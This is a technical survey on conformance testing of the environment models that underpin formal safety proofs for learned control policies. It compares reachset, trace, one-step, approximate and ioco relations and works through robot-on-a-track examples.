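# Conformance testing of environment models used to verify learned policies

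## What a multi-step proof about a learned policy assumes about its environment

A learned policy is a controller, in most current work a neural network, that engineers train instead of writing its rules by hand. It takes in an observation, such as the distance to an obstacle or the recent delays on an internet connection, and outputs an action, such as driving forward or sending data faster. Formal verification is the attempt to prove that the policy can never do a specified bad thing. Unlike a test run, which covers one situation, a proof covers a whole set of situations, often an infinite one.

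Some questions about a policy concern a single decision. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot that must not choose "forward" when its lidar shows an obstacle straight ahead. A solver can check this using the network and a range of sensor readings. Determining whether the robot will ever collide is harder because each action changes what the robot observes next, so the proof must also describe how the environment responds. Marzari and colleagues therefore treat multi-step verification as a reachability problem only where the dynamics are known or can be approximated conservatively.

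The environment model gives, for each state and action, the set of successor states that may follow. A person writes this model, and the proof covers only the policy and the model. It does not include the target system, which is the simulator or deployed machine that the model is meant to cover. Conformance testing checks whether the model allows everything the target system can do.

### The K-step query

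Write π for the policy, E(x, u) for the set of states the model allows after action u in state x, X₀ for the set of start states and B for the set of unsafe states. A K-step verification query puts the following question to a solver:

> Are there states x₀, x₁, …, x_K such that x₀ ∈ X₀, each xᵢ₊₁ ∈ E(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)), and at least one xᵢ ∈ B?

If the solver finds such states, they form a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, no run of the model under this policy reaches an unsafe state within K steps. The technique goes by the name of bounded model checking, and Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, applied it to policies trained by deep reinforcement learning, that is, neural networks trained by trial, error and reward. (Their formula folds the action into E, and their k counts states instead of transitions, so their k = 2 is a single step.)

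A network verifier normally reasons about one pass through one network. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) extends this to several steps with a tool called whiRL, which joins k copies of the policy network into one large network whose inputs are k successive states. Constraints on those inputs require the first state to be a start state and each later one to follow from its predecessor under the transition relation, the paper's term for the environment model. A constraint on the outputs encodes that something bad has happened. For a network of n nodes, the copying increases the worst-case effort from 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ.

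In their toy example, a small network has two inputs, both between −1 and 1. When its output is positive, the environment raises the inputs by at most ½, and otherwise it lowers them by at most ½. The question is whether the output can reach 10 within three successive states, so the query contains three copies of the network, with six inputs and three outputs. The network is trained, but the person who writes the query supplies the rule about ½ by hand. The printed formula for this rule ties input 1 to input 2, which belong to the same copy, although the description calls for tying input 1 to input 3. This is probably a misprint, but a solver would have accepted the formula as written.

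Now take a robot on a straight track with a wall at 10 m. Its position is x, in metres, and it starts somewhere in [0, 2]. At each step the policy commands u = 2 if x ≤ 7.85 and u = 0 otherwise. The environment model is

> x' = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1,

so the robot moves as commanded, give or take 10 cm. The unsafe states are those with x ≥ 10. A one-line rule stands in for the neural network, which means one can answer the query by hand. The furthest point from which the policy still drives is 7.85, and a step from there ends at 9.95 at most.

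| Step | Positions the model can reach |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 1.9 to 4.1 |
| 2 | 3.8 to 6.2 |
| 3 | 5.7 to 8.3 |
| 4 | 7.6 to 9.95 |

The four-step query therefore proves safety, but the five-step query does not, because in the model even a stationary robot can drift by 0.1 per step, which could take it from 9.95 to 10.05. A bounded proof does not cover any step after its last one. The same is true for real networks. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) describes bounded model checking of several neural-network controllers. For a pendulum, the first counterexample appeared at step 51, after about half an hour of computing.

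### How published queries describe the environment

Eliyahu and colleagues call the transition relation the most complex ingredient to define. Where an exact definition is too hard, they make it "overly permissive", so that it includes every step that is possible but may also include some that are not. A proof of safety still holds under such a relation, but a counterexample may not, because it may use a step that never occurs in practice.

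Their model for Aurora, a policy that sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet, mostly follows this strategy. A state consists of 30 numbers: the last ten values of each of three measurements of delay and packet loss. The transition relation requires the histories to shift by one place and ties the newest recorded sending rate to the policy's output. As described, it puts no further limit on how the network responds, so it is easy to believe that a real connection satisfies it.

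Other parts of these queries err in the opposite direction, by excluding inputs that could occur. Pensieve is a policy that picks the resolution for the next few seconds of a video. Two of its inputs are the past download times and the past throughputs, and their product should equal the size of the piece of video that the player downloaded. The solver cannot express this constraint because it accepts only linear ones. Kazak and colleagues therefore ran 160 queries, each with fixed download times and a realistic range of throughputs, rather than drop the constraint and allow every combination. They acknowledge that this did not cover all possible download times. The incomplete coverage did no harm for their purpose, because they were looking for violations and found them for both properties they checked.

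Fixing a quantity in the environment model matters when the verification result is "safe". Eliyahu and colleagues also fixed one of the two linked quantities, and they report no violation for k from 2 to 8 of a second property, which requires Pensieve to eventually stop choosing high resolutions on a very poor connection. This proof covers only the values they fixed, so a real player with other download times can take steps that the query did not cover.

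The proof about Custard, another congestion controller, has a similar weakness. Kazak and colleagues asked whether Custard, as the only sender on a link, could get stuck at a rate far below the link's capacity. They searched for a state in which the policy leaves its rate unchanged and then observes exactly the same state again, with constant latency and no packet loss throughout the recorded history. The solver found none, and they concluded that the system was correct. But measured latency on a real link varies slightly, so the connection may never return to exactly the same state, and Custard could stay stuck forever without contradicting the proof. They repeated the search with sending and receiving rates that differed slightly and again found no counterexample. This covers some of the variation, but the search as described still assumes constant latency.

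Eliyahu and colleagues' model of DeepRM, a scheduler for jobs in a computing cluster, keeps the queue unchanged whenever the policy decides to wait. Read literally, this means that no job can arrive during the wait. Their counterexamples for DeepRM do not depend on this assumption, since they appear at k = 1, before any transition, but a longer safety proof would depend on it.

The policies also changed, so the proofs are, strictly speaking, about substitutes for the originals. Aurora and Custard used an activation function that the solver could not handle, so the researchers trained substitutes with a different one and checked that the rewards were similar. In the whiRL experiments, versions that choose one action deterministically replaced the original Pensieve and DeepRM, which output probabilities over actions.

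Neither paper reports a comparison of its transition relation with recorded behaviour from a simulator or a live system. That is forgivable in work that aimed to show such queries are possible, and Eliyahu and colleagues warn readers that they verified variants of the three systems. But without that comparison, readers cannot take the papers' "safe" verdicts as statements about deployed software.

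In control engineering the model is usually a set of differential equations, which leaves less room for oversights of this sort, but the choice of equations still decides what the proof covers. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses adaptive cruise control as its running example and aims for a guarantee without any time limit. In its model, the car in front drives at constant speed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which documents a friendly competition between verification tools, includes a cruise-control benchmark in which the front car brakes suddenly and the property to be verified covers the next five seconds. Neither model is wrong, but a recording of that braking car is not a possible run of the first model, so the guarantee without a time limit does not cover those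 five seconds.

The environment model also includes assumptions about timing. Four of the five tools in that competition assumed that the network computes an action at fixed intervals and holds it in between. The fifth, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute its differing results on two benchmarks to this difference in abstraction.

### When the proof carries over

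Let S₀ be the set of states in which the target system can start, and F(x, u) the set of states it can move to from x under action u. If the outcome also depends on a variable that x leaves out, such as motor temperature, then F(x, u) contains the outcomes for every value of that variable that can occur. Let Rₖ be the set of states that the model can reach in exactly k steps under the policy π. Then R₀ = X₀, and Rₖ₊₁ is the union of E(x, π(x)) over all x in Rₖ.

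The inclusion result needs two premises:

1. Every real start state is in the model's start set: S₀ ⊆ X₀.
2. For every k < K and every x in Rₖ, the model allows every real successor: F(x, π(x)) ⊆ E(x, π(x)).

**Claim.** Every real run s₀, s₁, …, s_K under the policy π is also a run of the model, and sₖ lies in Rₖ for every k up to K.

**Proof.** By induction on k. The state s₀ lies in S₀, hence by premise 1 in X₀ = R₀. Now suppose that the run up to sₖ is a run of the model and that sₖ lies in Rₖ, for some k < K. The next state sₖ₊₁ lies in F(sₖ, π(sₖ)), because the run is real. Premise 2 applies, because sₖ is in Rₖ, and it puts sₖ₊₁ in E(sₖ, π(sₖ)). So the model allows this transition too, and sₖ₊₁ is in Rₖ₊₁. ∎

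If the solver has shown that none of the sets R₀, …, R_K contains an unsafe state, then no real run reaches an unsafe state at steps 0 through K. The only difficulty is in establishing premise 2, which is a claim about the world that no solver can check.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) also requires its computed successor sets to include every trajectory that the true system could take. It also bounds the states that the system passes through between control steps, which the argument above ignores. The "true system" in the paper is a differential equation, and the theorem shows that the equation is safe if the computed sets are. To extend this result to a physical vehicle, someone must still show that the equation's trajectories include every trajectory the vehicle could take.

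Both premises are one-directional, so the model may allow any amount of behaviour that never happens and the proof still carries over. However, the extra behaviour may prevent the solver from proving safety for a policy that is in fact safe, and Kresse and colleagues note that a failure to certify a controller does not show it to be unsafe. At the extreme, a model that allows every transition satisfies premise 2 for any target system, but almost nothing can be proved from it.

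Suppose the real robot moves 10% further than commanded, so that x' = x + 1.1u. From 1.24 it goes to 3.44, then 5.64, then 7.84, which is just short of the threshold. The policy therefore commands one more move, and the robot arrives at 10.04, through the wall. The four-step proof is still correct about the model, but Premise 2 fails on the first step, because from 1.24 the model allows only positions from 3.14 to 3.34 and the robot is at 3.44.

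Ordinary test drives could easily miss this. Only starts between 1.2 and 1.25 end in a collision. That is one fortieth of the start range, so twenty drives from random starts would all avoid a collision about 60% of the time. Comparing single steps reveals the problem immediately, because every driving step overshoots the command by 0.2 m and the model allows only 0.1 m. But the positions 3.44, 5.64 and 7.84 all lie inside the intervals that the model can reach at steps 1, 2 and 3, so someone who checked only those intervals would see nothing wrong until the robot hit the wall. This is one reason the choice between one-step, trace and reachset conformance matters.

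A model that is accurate on average can fail in the same way. Suppose a different robot moves exactly as commanded except on a slippery strip of floor between 7.8 and 7.85, where a commanded 2 m becomes 2.2 m. Averaged over all starts and the first four steps, the model's prediction without disturbance is off by 1.25 mm, well within the 100 mm that the model allows for. Yet from 1.84 this robot goes to 3.84, 5.84, 7.84 and 10.04. The solver's verdict covers every run, so premise 2 has to hold for every transition it applies to, and a small mean error doesn't guarantee that.

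However, premise 2 does not cover most of the state space. For the four-step proof, the model has to be right only at positions between 0 and 8.3, and only for the action that the policy chooses there. The model can be wrong about what the robot would do if it reversed, or if it received a drive command at 9 m. We also don't need to know in advance where the real robot can go, because the sets Rₖ come from the model and the induction shows that the real states stay inside them. Teuber and colleagues similarly limit what they require of the network, the other half of the loop. Its actions must stay within a provably safe control strategy only on states inside an inductive invariant, a set that the controlled system never leaves once inside.

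Invariants are also the usual way to prove a property without a fixed time limit. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest them for this purpose and point to initial results in Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), *Towards Scalable Verification of RL-Driven Systems*. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) presents a tool that uses a related method, k-induction, which first proves the property for the first k steps and then proves that whenever the property has held for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next one. The transition relation is a premise in both methods, so a proof without a time limit depends on the environment model just as a bounded one does. It generally requires more of the model. If the proof rests on an invariant, a check of premise 2 has to cover every state in that invariant, including states that the system may reach only after months of operation.

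## Choosing the conformance relation that carries the proof over

Premise 2 compares full states. It requires the real successor state after each action to be among those the model allows. Engineers often cannot measure the full state. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, recorded the hydraulic pressure and torque of a car brake on a test bench, but had to estimate the friction between pad and disk from those two signals. In such cases engineers can only compare outputs, the quantities that sensors report. Not every way of comparing outputs carries over a proof about a policy that reacts to what it observes.

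A conformance relation defines exactly when a model covers a target system. Most of these relations come from work on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process. *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (Rausch and Oehlerking, 2018) and *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2019) survey them. A useful relation has a property that Rausch and Oehlerking call transference, which means that if the target system conforms to the model and the model satisfies a specification, the target system satisfies it too. They want the relation to be as permissive as possible, so that many models qualify, but strong enough to transfer the properties that matter.

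### Reachset, trace and one-step conformance

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, define three relations in one notation. Let T be the target system, M the model, and m a test case, which consists of an initial state and an input sequence. Because of disturbances and noise, the same test case can turn out differently each time, so every system S has a set of possible results:

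- Yₖ(S, m) is the set of outputs that S can produce at step k.
- Tr(S, m) is the set of complete output traces (y₀, y₁, …, y_K) that S can produce.
- Z(S, m) is the set of complete joint traces, which record the states as well as the outputs.

| Relation | Condition for every test case m |
| --- | --- |
| Reachset conformance | Yₖ(T, m) ⊆ Yₖ(M, m) at every step k |
| Trace conformance | Tr(T, m) ⊆ Tr(M, m) |
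| Simulation conformance | Z(T, m) ⊆ Z(M, m) |

"Simulation" is meant here as in the theory of computation, where one system simulates another if it can match the other's every step. In practice this is one-step conformance. The state summarises everything in the past that affects the future, so one can cut a measured trace into single transitions and check each separately, starting from the measured state. If the model allows every transition, it also allows the whole trace. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff prove this for their class of models, in which the disturbance can take a new value at every step. The result would fail for a model with an unknown constant, such as the weight of a robot's load, because there may be no single weight that fits every transition, even if each one fits some weight.

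A recording of a swinging pendulum can be checked against a model under three conformance relations. Reachset conformance requires each measured angle to lie in the interval that the model can reach at that step. Trace conformance requires a single run of the model to produce all the measured angles. One-step conformance also needs the measured angular velocity. At every step, a single admissible disturbance must both take the measured angle and velocity to the next measured pair and account for the sensor reading.

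One-step conformance implies trace conformance, which in turn implies reachset conformance, but neither converse holds. The first implication holds because deleting the states from a joint trace leaves an output trace. The second holds because the outputs possible at step k are the k-th entries of the possible traces.

The paper shows the gap between reachset and trace conformance with a pendulum that hangs at rest. No torque acts on it, and the only disturbance is a single knock at the start, which shifts the angle by a or −a and leaves the velocity at zero. The angle at step 1 is therefore a or −a. It is the same at step 2 because the velocity at step 1 is still zero, and gravity moves the pendulum only after that. The sets of reachable angles are thus Y₁ = Y₂ = {−a, a}. Each entry of the sequence (a, −a) is in the set for its step, but no run of the pendulum produces the sequence, since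 y₁ = a requires one knock and y₂ = −a requires the other.

Now suppose the target system always swings to the opposite side between steps 1 and 2, so its only traces are (a, −a) and (−a, a). The pendulum model is reachset-conformant to this system, although the two share no traces.

### Properties that each relation transfers

Under reachset conformance, an output that the model cannot produce at step k is one that the target system cannot produce at step k either. That is enough to transfer "the angle never exceeds 2a". It is not enough for "the angle changes by less than a between steps 1 and 2", which holds in every run of the pendulum model and in no run of the system that switches sides. (Reachset conformance also transfers formulas in reachset temporal logic, but these describe the whole set of reachable outputs at each time, not individual runs.)

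Trace conformance does transfer the statement about the change in angle. More generally, it transfers properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing a single run with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Rausch and Oehlerking found a proof in the literature for pairs of systems with identical traces, but none for one-way inclusion between systems that mix continuous motion with discrete jumps. One-way inclusion is still enough, because an LTL property holds for a system if it holds on every trace, and every trace of the target system is also a trace of the model.

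One-step conformance also carries over properties of the state, which trace conformance can miss. Suppose a robot's only output is its position, and the model keeps the motor at 20 °C while the real motor heats up to 80 °C without affecting the motion. The output traces agree exactly, so trace conformance holds. But the property "the motor stays below 60 °C" does not carry over, because it is true of the model and false of the robot.

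None of the three relations transfers claims that something is possible, such as "the robot can always get back to its charger", because the model may contain a way back that the real robot lacks. Such claims are written in a different language, computation tree logic (CTL), and Rausch and Oehlerking note that ordinary simulation transfers only a fragment of it. Transferring all of CTL requires bisimulation, in which each system can match the other's steps. A deliberately permissive environment model rules out bisimulation.

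Rausch and Oehlerking define trace conformance so that the target system has to match the model only on inputs that the model admits, and may do anything on other inputs. They point out that the relation is therefore transitive only when the input sets agree. Someone who compares the environment model with a simulator, and the simulator with the hardware, cannot conclude that the hardware conforms to the environment model if the hardware tests left out commands that the environment model admits.

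### Why trace conformance survives feedback

All these definitions fix the input sequence before the run begins, but a policy chooses each input after receiving the latest output. Trace conformance still carries over to inputs chosen this way.

**Claim.** Suppose Tr(T, m) ⊆ Tr(M, m) for every test case m, and let π be a deterministic policy that sets uₖ = π(y₀, …, yₖ). Then every output trace of T under π is also an output trace of M under π.

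**Proof.** Take a run of T under π, with outputs y₀, …, y_K and inputs u₀, …, u_{K−1}. Write the inputs down as a list, and let m be the test case that starts in the same initial state and plays this list back. T can produce the outputs y₀, …, y_K in test case m, because its response depends on the inputs and not on where they came from. By trace conformance, M can produce exactly the same outputs in m. Now compare the list with what the policy would have done in this run of M. Before choosing its k-th input it would have received y₀, …, yₖ, so it would have chosen π(y₀, …, yₖ) = uₖ, which is the input on the list. The run of M with the fixed list is therefore also a run of M under π. ∎

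A "safe" verdict therefore carries over as it did for states, provided again that the query's start set includes every real initial state.

The proof carries over only if y contains everything the policy takes as input. If the policy also uses a camera image and the tests compare only positions, a run of the model can match all the positions and still lead the policy to a different action. Preprocessing can cause the same problem. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff low-pass filtered the recordings of an industrial robot before using them, and state that their guarantees refer to the filtered signals. The guarantees therefore don't cover a policy that receives the raw signals.

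The argument still works if the policy has memory, since π may depend on the whole history. It also works if the policy picks randomly from a set of actions, as long as the query allows the whole set.

### Why reachset conformance need not

Both systems first output y₀ = b, where b is a disturbance that is either 0 or 1. After they receive an input u, the real system outputs y₁ = b + 2u and the model outputs y₁ = (1 − b) + 2u.

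| System | b | y₀ | y₁ for a fixed u | y₁ when u = y₀ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real system | 0 | 0 | 2u | 0 |
| Real system | 1 | 1 | 2u + 1 | 3 |
| Model | 0 | 0 | 2u + 1 | 1 |
| Model | 1 | 1 | 2u | 2 |

For any fixed u, both systems have Y₀ = {0, 1} and Y₁ = {2u, 2u + 1}, so reachset conformance holds in both directions. Under the policy u = y₀, the real system reaches 0 and 3, while the model reaches 1 and 2. If outputs of 3 or more are unsafe, a solver will correctly prove the model safe, but the real system will fail every time b = 1.

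More tests with inputs fixed in advance would not help, because every measured output would still lie in the model's reachable set. Within a run, a high y₀ comes with a high y₁ in reality but with a low y₁ in the model. Comparing outputs one step at a time misses this difference, but a policy that reacts to y₀ depends on how the two outputs are related. The model immediately fails trace conformance, as it should, because with u = 0 the real traces are (0, 0) and (1, 1), while the model's are (0, 1) and (1, 0).

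Reachset conformance is popular in safety verification, and Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff attribute its popularity to its balance between computing effort and formal guarantees.

### The theorem that reachset conformance is closed under feedback

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to contradict the example. They show that if each component of a system is modelled separately and every component model is reachset-conformant, then connecting the models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop gives a reachset-conformant model.

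For feedback there are two conditions. The component's model has to be reachset-conformant for every admissible initial state and input sequence, and the feedback has to be strictly causal, which means that the input at step k depends only on outputs up to step k − 1. The example meets both: u is the input at step 1 and depends only on y₀. (It is essential that b is a disturbance. The definition compares both systems from the same initial state, so if b were part of that state, the real system would output 2u from b = 0 and the model 2u + 1, and they would not conform even without a policy.)

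The apparent contradiction arises because the proof defines the closed loop in terms of sets. At each step, it collects all the outputs possible so far, combining any output at one step with any output at another. It passes these combinations through the feedback to get a set of input sequences, then computes every output the component could produce under any of those inputs and any disturbance. In the example, the model's outputs at step 0 are {0, 1}, so the inputs are also {0, 1}. Input 0 gives outputs 0 and 1, and input 1 gives outputs 2 and 3. The resulting set is {0, 1, 2, 3}, which contains the real system's 0 and 3.

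So the theorem is true for this set computation but false for the exact runs of the model under the policy, which reach only 1 and 2. The theorem's statement does not make this distinction clear, because it describes the connected model as the original system with each component replaced by its model, which a reader could easily take to mean the exact runs.

An unrolled K-step query checks exact runs because it ties each action to the output of the same run. It therefore does not compute the sets that the theorem is about, so the theorem does not justify transferring the query's "safe" verdict to the real system. If the model is known only to be reachset-conformant, that verdict may be wrong, as it is in the example.

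One could instead verify the policy with a computation that drops the tie between outputs and actions. This is sound but loses a lot of precision. The robot on the track, for example, stops driving beyond 7.85 m. After three steps its model allows positions from 5.7 to 8.3 m, and the policy's possible commands there are 0 and 2. If the analysis allows any position to go with any command, the robot may drive on from 8.3 m and reach 10.4 m, which is past the wall, so the four-step proof fails.

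Another option is to test the closed loop. Once the policy is fixed, the policy and robot together form a system without external inputs, and the test checks whether its outputs at each step lie in the set that the model reaches under the same policy. If they always do, output safety transfers by the definition of reachset conformance alone. In the example with b, this test would quickly turn up an output of 0 or 3. But it requires running the policy on the real system before anyone knows that it is safe, and the result applies only to that policy, so the tests must be repeated after retraining. Trace conformance for all input sequences is harder to establish, but it covers every later policy that uses the same observations.

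### Relations that allow a distance

Exact inclusion is of little use for a deterministic model, because the model has only one output trace per test case and any real system will deviate from it by some amount. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that industrial tools such as Simulink rarely support nondeterministic models, and propose measuring how far apart two systems are. They argue that checking the specification directly on the implementation is not always possible, because a bought-in component may allow too little observation, parts of a specification often exist only in plain language, and much of a complex system's behaviour has no specification at all.

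The simplest such relation is ε-approximate trace conformance. It requires that, for every input sequence and every output trace of the target system, the model has a trace that stays within ε of that output trace at all times.

Under this definition, a short delay can require a large ε. The brake that Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tested has a hydraulic unit with a dead time of 0.14 s. Suppose a model omits this delay but is otherwise perfect. When the pressure jumps by 50 bar, the model is wrong by 50 bar for 0.14 s, so ε must be at least 50 bar, even though the two curves have the same shape.

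Abbas and colleagues therefore allow a deviation in time as well. Two traces y and y′ are (τ, ε)-close if

> for every time t there is a time s with |t − s| ≤ τ and d(y(t), y′(s)) ≤ ε, and the same holds with y and y′ exchanged,

where d is the distance between two outputs. With τ = 0.14 s, the model without the delay fits with ε = 0.

The matching does not have to preserve the order of events. A short pulse of height 1 followed 0.1 s later by one of height 2 is (0.1, 0)-close to the same two pulses in reverse order. A property such as "the small pulse comes before the large one" therefore does not transfer. Rausch and Oehlerking describe two stricter relations that do preserve the order. Quesel's ε-δ-similarity limits the matching to stretching and compressing the time axis. Skorokhod conformance, which Deshmukh and colleagues introduced, does the same and uses a single bound for both kinds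 of deviation:

> there is an order-preserving retiming r with |r(t) − t| ≤ ε and d(y(t), y′(r(t))) ≤ ε for all t.

A single number makes it easy to rank models, but the ranking depends on the units. If time is in seconds and position in metres, ε = 0.1 allows deviations of 0.1 s and 10 cm. If time is in milliseconds, the same ε allows a time deviation of only 0.1 ms.

For nondeterministic systems, the direction of the comparison matters too. *Towards composition of conformant systems* (Abbas and Fainekos, 2015) defines a system T₂ as conforming to T₁ if T₂ can approximately match every run of T₁, and in its example T₁ is the model and T₂ the implementation. To transfer safety from the model to the implementation, the model must instead approximately match every run of the implementation. With a permissive environment model, the target system must therefore be T₁ and the model T₂. The direction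 makes no difference when both systems are deterministic, because each has only one run per test case.

Approximate simulation is the counterpart for states. It uses a relation R between states of the target system and states of the model, with these requirements:

1. Related states have outputs at most ε apart.
2. Whenever the target system takes a step from a state, the model can take a step from any related state, with an input label at most τ away, so that the new states are again related.
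3. Every initial state of the target system has a related initial state in the model.

Abbas and Fainekos prove that such a relation implies conformance of whole runs with the same τ and ε, as long as deviations in the labels do not accumulate from step to step.

A single ε for the whole run works poorly for some systems. The robot that moves 10% further than commanded is 0.2 m away from the undisturbed model after one move and 0.8 m after four, so ε has to grow with the number of steps. A disturbance of ±0.2 m per step covers this robot in runs of any length.

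### Tightening the property by ε

To transfer a property through an approximate relation, one must prove a stricter version of it for the model. If B is the set of unsafe outputs, the proof must show that the model's outputs always stay more than ε away from B. Since the relation guarantees that every real output is within ε of some model output, no real output can then be in B.

If the relation also allows a deviation τ in time, the time window in which a property carries over to the real system shrinks. Rausch and Oehlerking give the property "between time 1 and time 3, the velocity is greater than 10". If the model satisfies it, it follows only that the real system's velocity is greater than 10 − ε between 1 + τ and 3 − τ. With τ = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, that is a velocity above 9.5 between 1.2 and 2.8. For the original property to carry over to the real system, the model's velocity must be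 proved to be above 10.5 between 0.8 and 3.2.

This calculation is valid only if ε bounds the distance between the runs that the property is about. With a policy, those are closed-loop runs, and an ε measured with fixed inputs does not by itself bound the distance between them. Suppose tests with fixed commands show that the real robot always stays within 4 cm of some run of the model, and that under the policy the model never gets beyond 9.95 m in four steps. The proof may still fail to transfer, even though 9.95 is below the tightened limit of 10 − 0.04 = 9.96. The real robot may be at 7.85 while the matching model run is at 7.89, and the policy may tell the robot to drive again at 7.85 but tell the model to stop at 7.89. If the model were also given the drive command, it could reach 7.89 + 2 + 0.1 = 9.99, and the real robot could be 4 cm further on, at 10.03. The verification never included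 this model run because the policy would have stopped the model at 7.89.

The remedy is to add ε to the model as output noise. The model then outputs x + v, where v can take any value with |v| ≤ ε, and both the policy and the safety property use x + v. Every real trace is an exact trace of this wider model, so the proof for trace conformance under feedback applies. In the example, the highest output at step 4 becomes 9.95 + 2ε, because noise of up to ε enters twice, when the policy decides and when the robot arrives. The proof therefore holds for any ε below 2.5 cm, half the limit given by the simple tightening.

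Abbas and Fainekos instead prove a small-gain theorem, which gives sufficient conditions for a feedback loop to remain conformant when a conformant component replaces one of its parts. Informally, small-gain conditions require that a deviation does not grow as it travels around the loop. Any such condition is difficult to meet when the policy has a sharp threshold, because a difference of a centimetre at 7.85 m determines whether the robot moves 2 m.

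### Input-output conformance

For software that exchanges discrete messages, the standard relation is input-output conformance, or ioco, which Tretmans introduced. Let σ be a sequence of inputs and outputs, and let out(S after σ) be the set of outputs that system S can give next. Then T conforms to M if

> out(T after σ) ⊆ out(M after σ) for every sequence σ that M allows.

The ioco relation is close to trace conformance, but it also counts silence, called quiescence, as an output. If the model of a job scheduler allows only "accept" or "reject" after a request, a scheduler that hangs violates ioco, whereas comparing only the messages sent would miss the fault. A timed version, tioco, treats the passage of time as an output, which reduces the need for a special symbol for silence.

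The other feature of ioco is that it constrains the target system only after sequences that the model allows. If the model does not define what happens after a certain input, the target system may do anything there. This is dangerous for a K-step query because, if the policy chooses an action for which the model has no successor state, the run ends in the query and can't contribute a counterexample. Premise 2 excludes this case, because a real successor cannot lie in an empty set. Relying on ioco therefore requires a separate check that the model accepts every action the policy can choose. If it does, ioco conformance still holds when the policy chooses actions based on the system's outputs, because the model allows each new output after the same history, and so the policy's next action is the same in both.

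Van Osch extended ioco to systems that combine discrete events with continuous motion, and called the result hybrid ioco, or hioco. Rausch and Oehlerking treat it as essentially the same notion as trace conformance, expressed in transitions instead of traces. Other names for this notion include language inclusion, behavioural inclusion and refinement. In *Conformance Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Mohaqeqi, Mousavi and Taha (2014) compare hioco with (τ, ε)-closeness and prove under which assumptions the two coincide.

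### Which relation to require

For an unrolled query about a learned policy, one-step conformance is the natural choice if the tests can record the full state, as they usually can in a simulator. Otherwise, the choice is trace conformance over all the policy's inputs and every quantity in the safety property. The weaker relations are enough when there is no feedback or when the analysis compensates for what they omit.

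| Property to transfer | What the tests must record | Policy in the loop? | Relation to require |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs avoid an unsafe set | Outputs | No, inputs fixed in advance | Reachset conformance |
| Outputs avoid an unsafe set | Outputs, including all policy inputs | Yes, with a set computation that lets any reachable output go with any possible action | Reachset conformance |
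| Outputs avoid an unsafe set, for one fixed policy | Outputs of closed-loop runs | Yes, the tests run the policy itself | Reachset conformance of the closed loop |
| Outputs avoid an unsafe set | Outputs, including all policy inputs | Yes, with an unrolled K-step query | Trace conformance |
| Order or change of outputs within a run (LTL) | Outputs, including any policy inputs | Yes or no | Trace conformance |
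| Any property of the state | Full state and outputs | Yes or no | One-step conformance |
| Output property with a margin, deterministic model | Outputs with time stamps | No; with a policy, add ε to the model as output noise or meet a small-gain condition | ε-approximate trace conformance, or (τ, ε)-closeness or Skorokhod conformance if there are delays |
| Permitted responses to discrete messages | Inputs, outputs and silences | Yes, if the model accepts every action of the policy | ioco |

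## Checking a recorded trace against the environment model

The smallest conformance test checks whether the environment model could have produced a single recording of the target system. This works only if the recording and the model describe the same quantities, so the first step is to list everything that the verification query fixes.

### What the query fixes

For the robot on the track, with one decision per second, the list might look like this:

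| Fixed by the query | In the robot's query | What to log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State variables | Position x | Position |
| Units | Metres | Raw sensor value and its conversion |
| Step length | 1 s | Time stamp of every decision |
| Meaning of the action | u is the distance to travel in this step | The command as the policy sent it, and the distance the wheels turned |
| Delays | None | Times at which the motors start and stop |
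| Observation map | The policy receives x itself | The exact input to the policy |
| Start set | 0 to 2 m | Position at the first decision |
| Other agents | None, and the wall stays at 10 m | Position of the wall |

If a row has no matching signal, no trace can reveal a mistake in it.

Environment models can easily get actions and delays wrong. In *Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models*, Hartung, Hess and colleagues (2017) recorded a Volkswagen Passat that steered itself through lane changes, swerves and slaloms. The steering angle and acceleration that its controller requested differed considerably from what the car did, because of message delays, slow actuators and a misconfigured acceleration control. In one test run, a model that assumed the car applied each steering request at once had an error of more than 2°. A simple actuator model, in which the angle gradually approaches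 the requested one, reduced the error to about 0.5°. A learned policy also outputs requests, so its environment model has to take those requests as input and model how the system responds.

### With the full state in the log

If the log contains the whole state, you can check the trace without a solver by substituting the state, action and next state from each row into the transition constraints and evaluating them. For the robot, the residual x' − x − u must lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

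Suppose a technician takes the robot that moves 10% further than commanded, drives it by hand for three steps, and then lets the policy control it for one.

| x (m) | u (m) | Predicted x' (m) | Measured x' (m) | Residual (m) | Allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.55 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 1.55 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.65 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 2.65 | 0 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 0 | Yes |
| 2.65 | 2 | 4.65 | 4.85 | 0.20 | No |

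This one failure makes premise 2 false, because the model can reach 2.65 m after one step and the policy commands 2 there. The four-step proof therefore does not apply to this robot. No number of logs with u ≤ 1 could have revealed the failure, because the residual is a tenth of the command. Most of those logs are also irrelevant, since the policy only commands 0 or 2.

A program can wrongly report a violation when the residual is exactly 0.1. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 2.1 − 1 − 1 evaluates to 0.10000000000000009, which is greater than 0.1. Using exact fractions or allowing a tolerance of a micrometre solves the problem.

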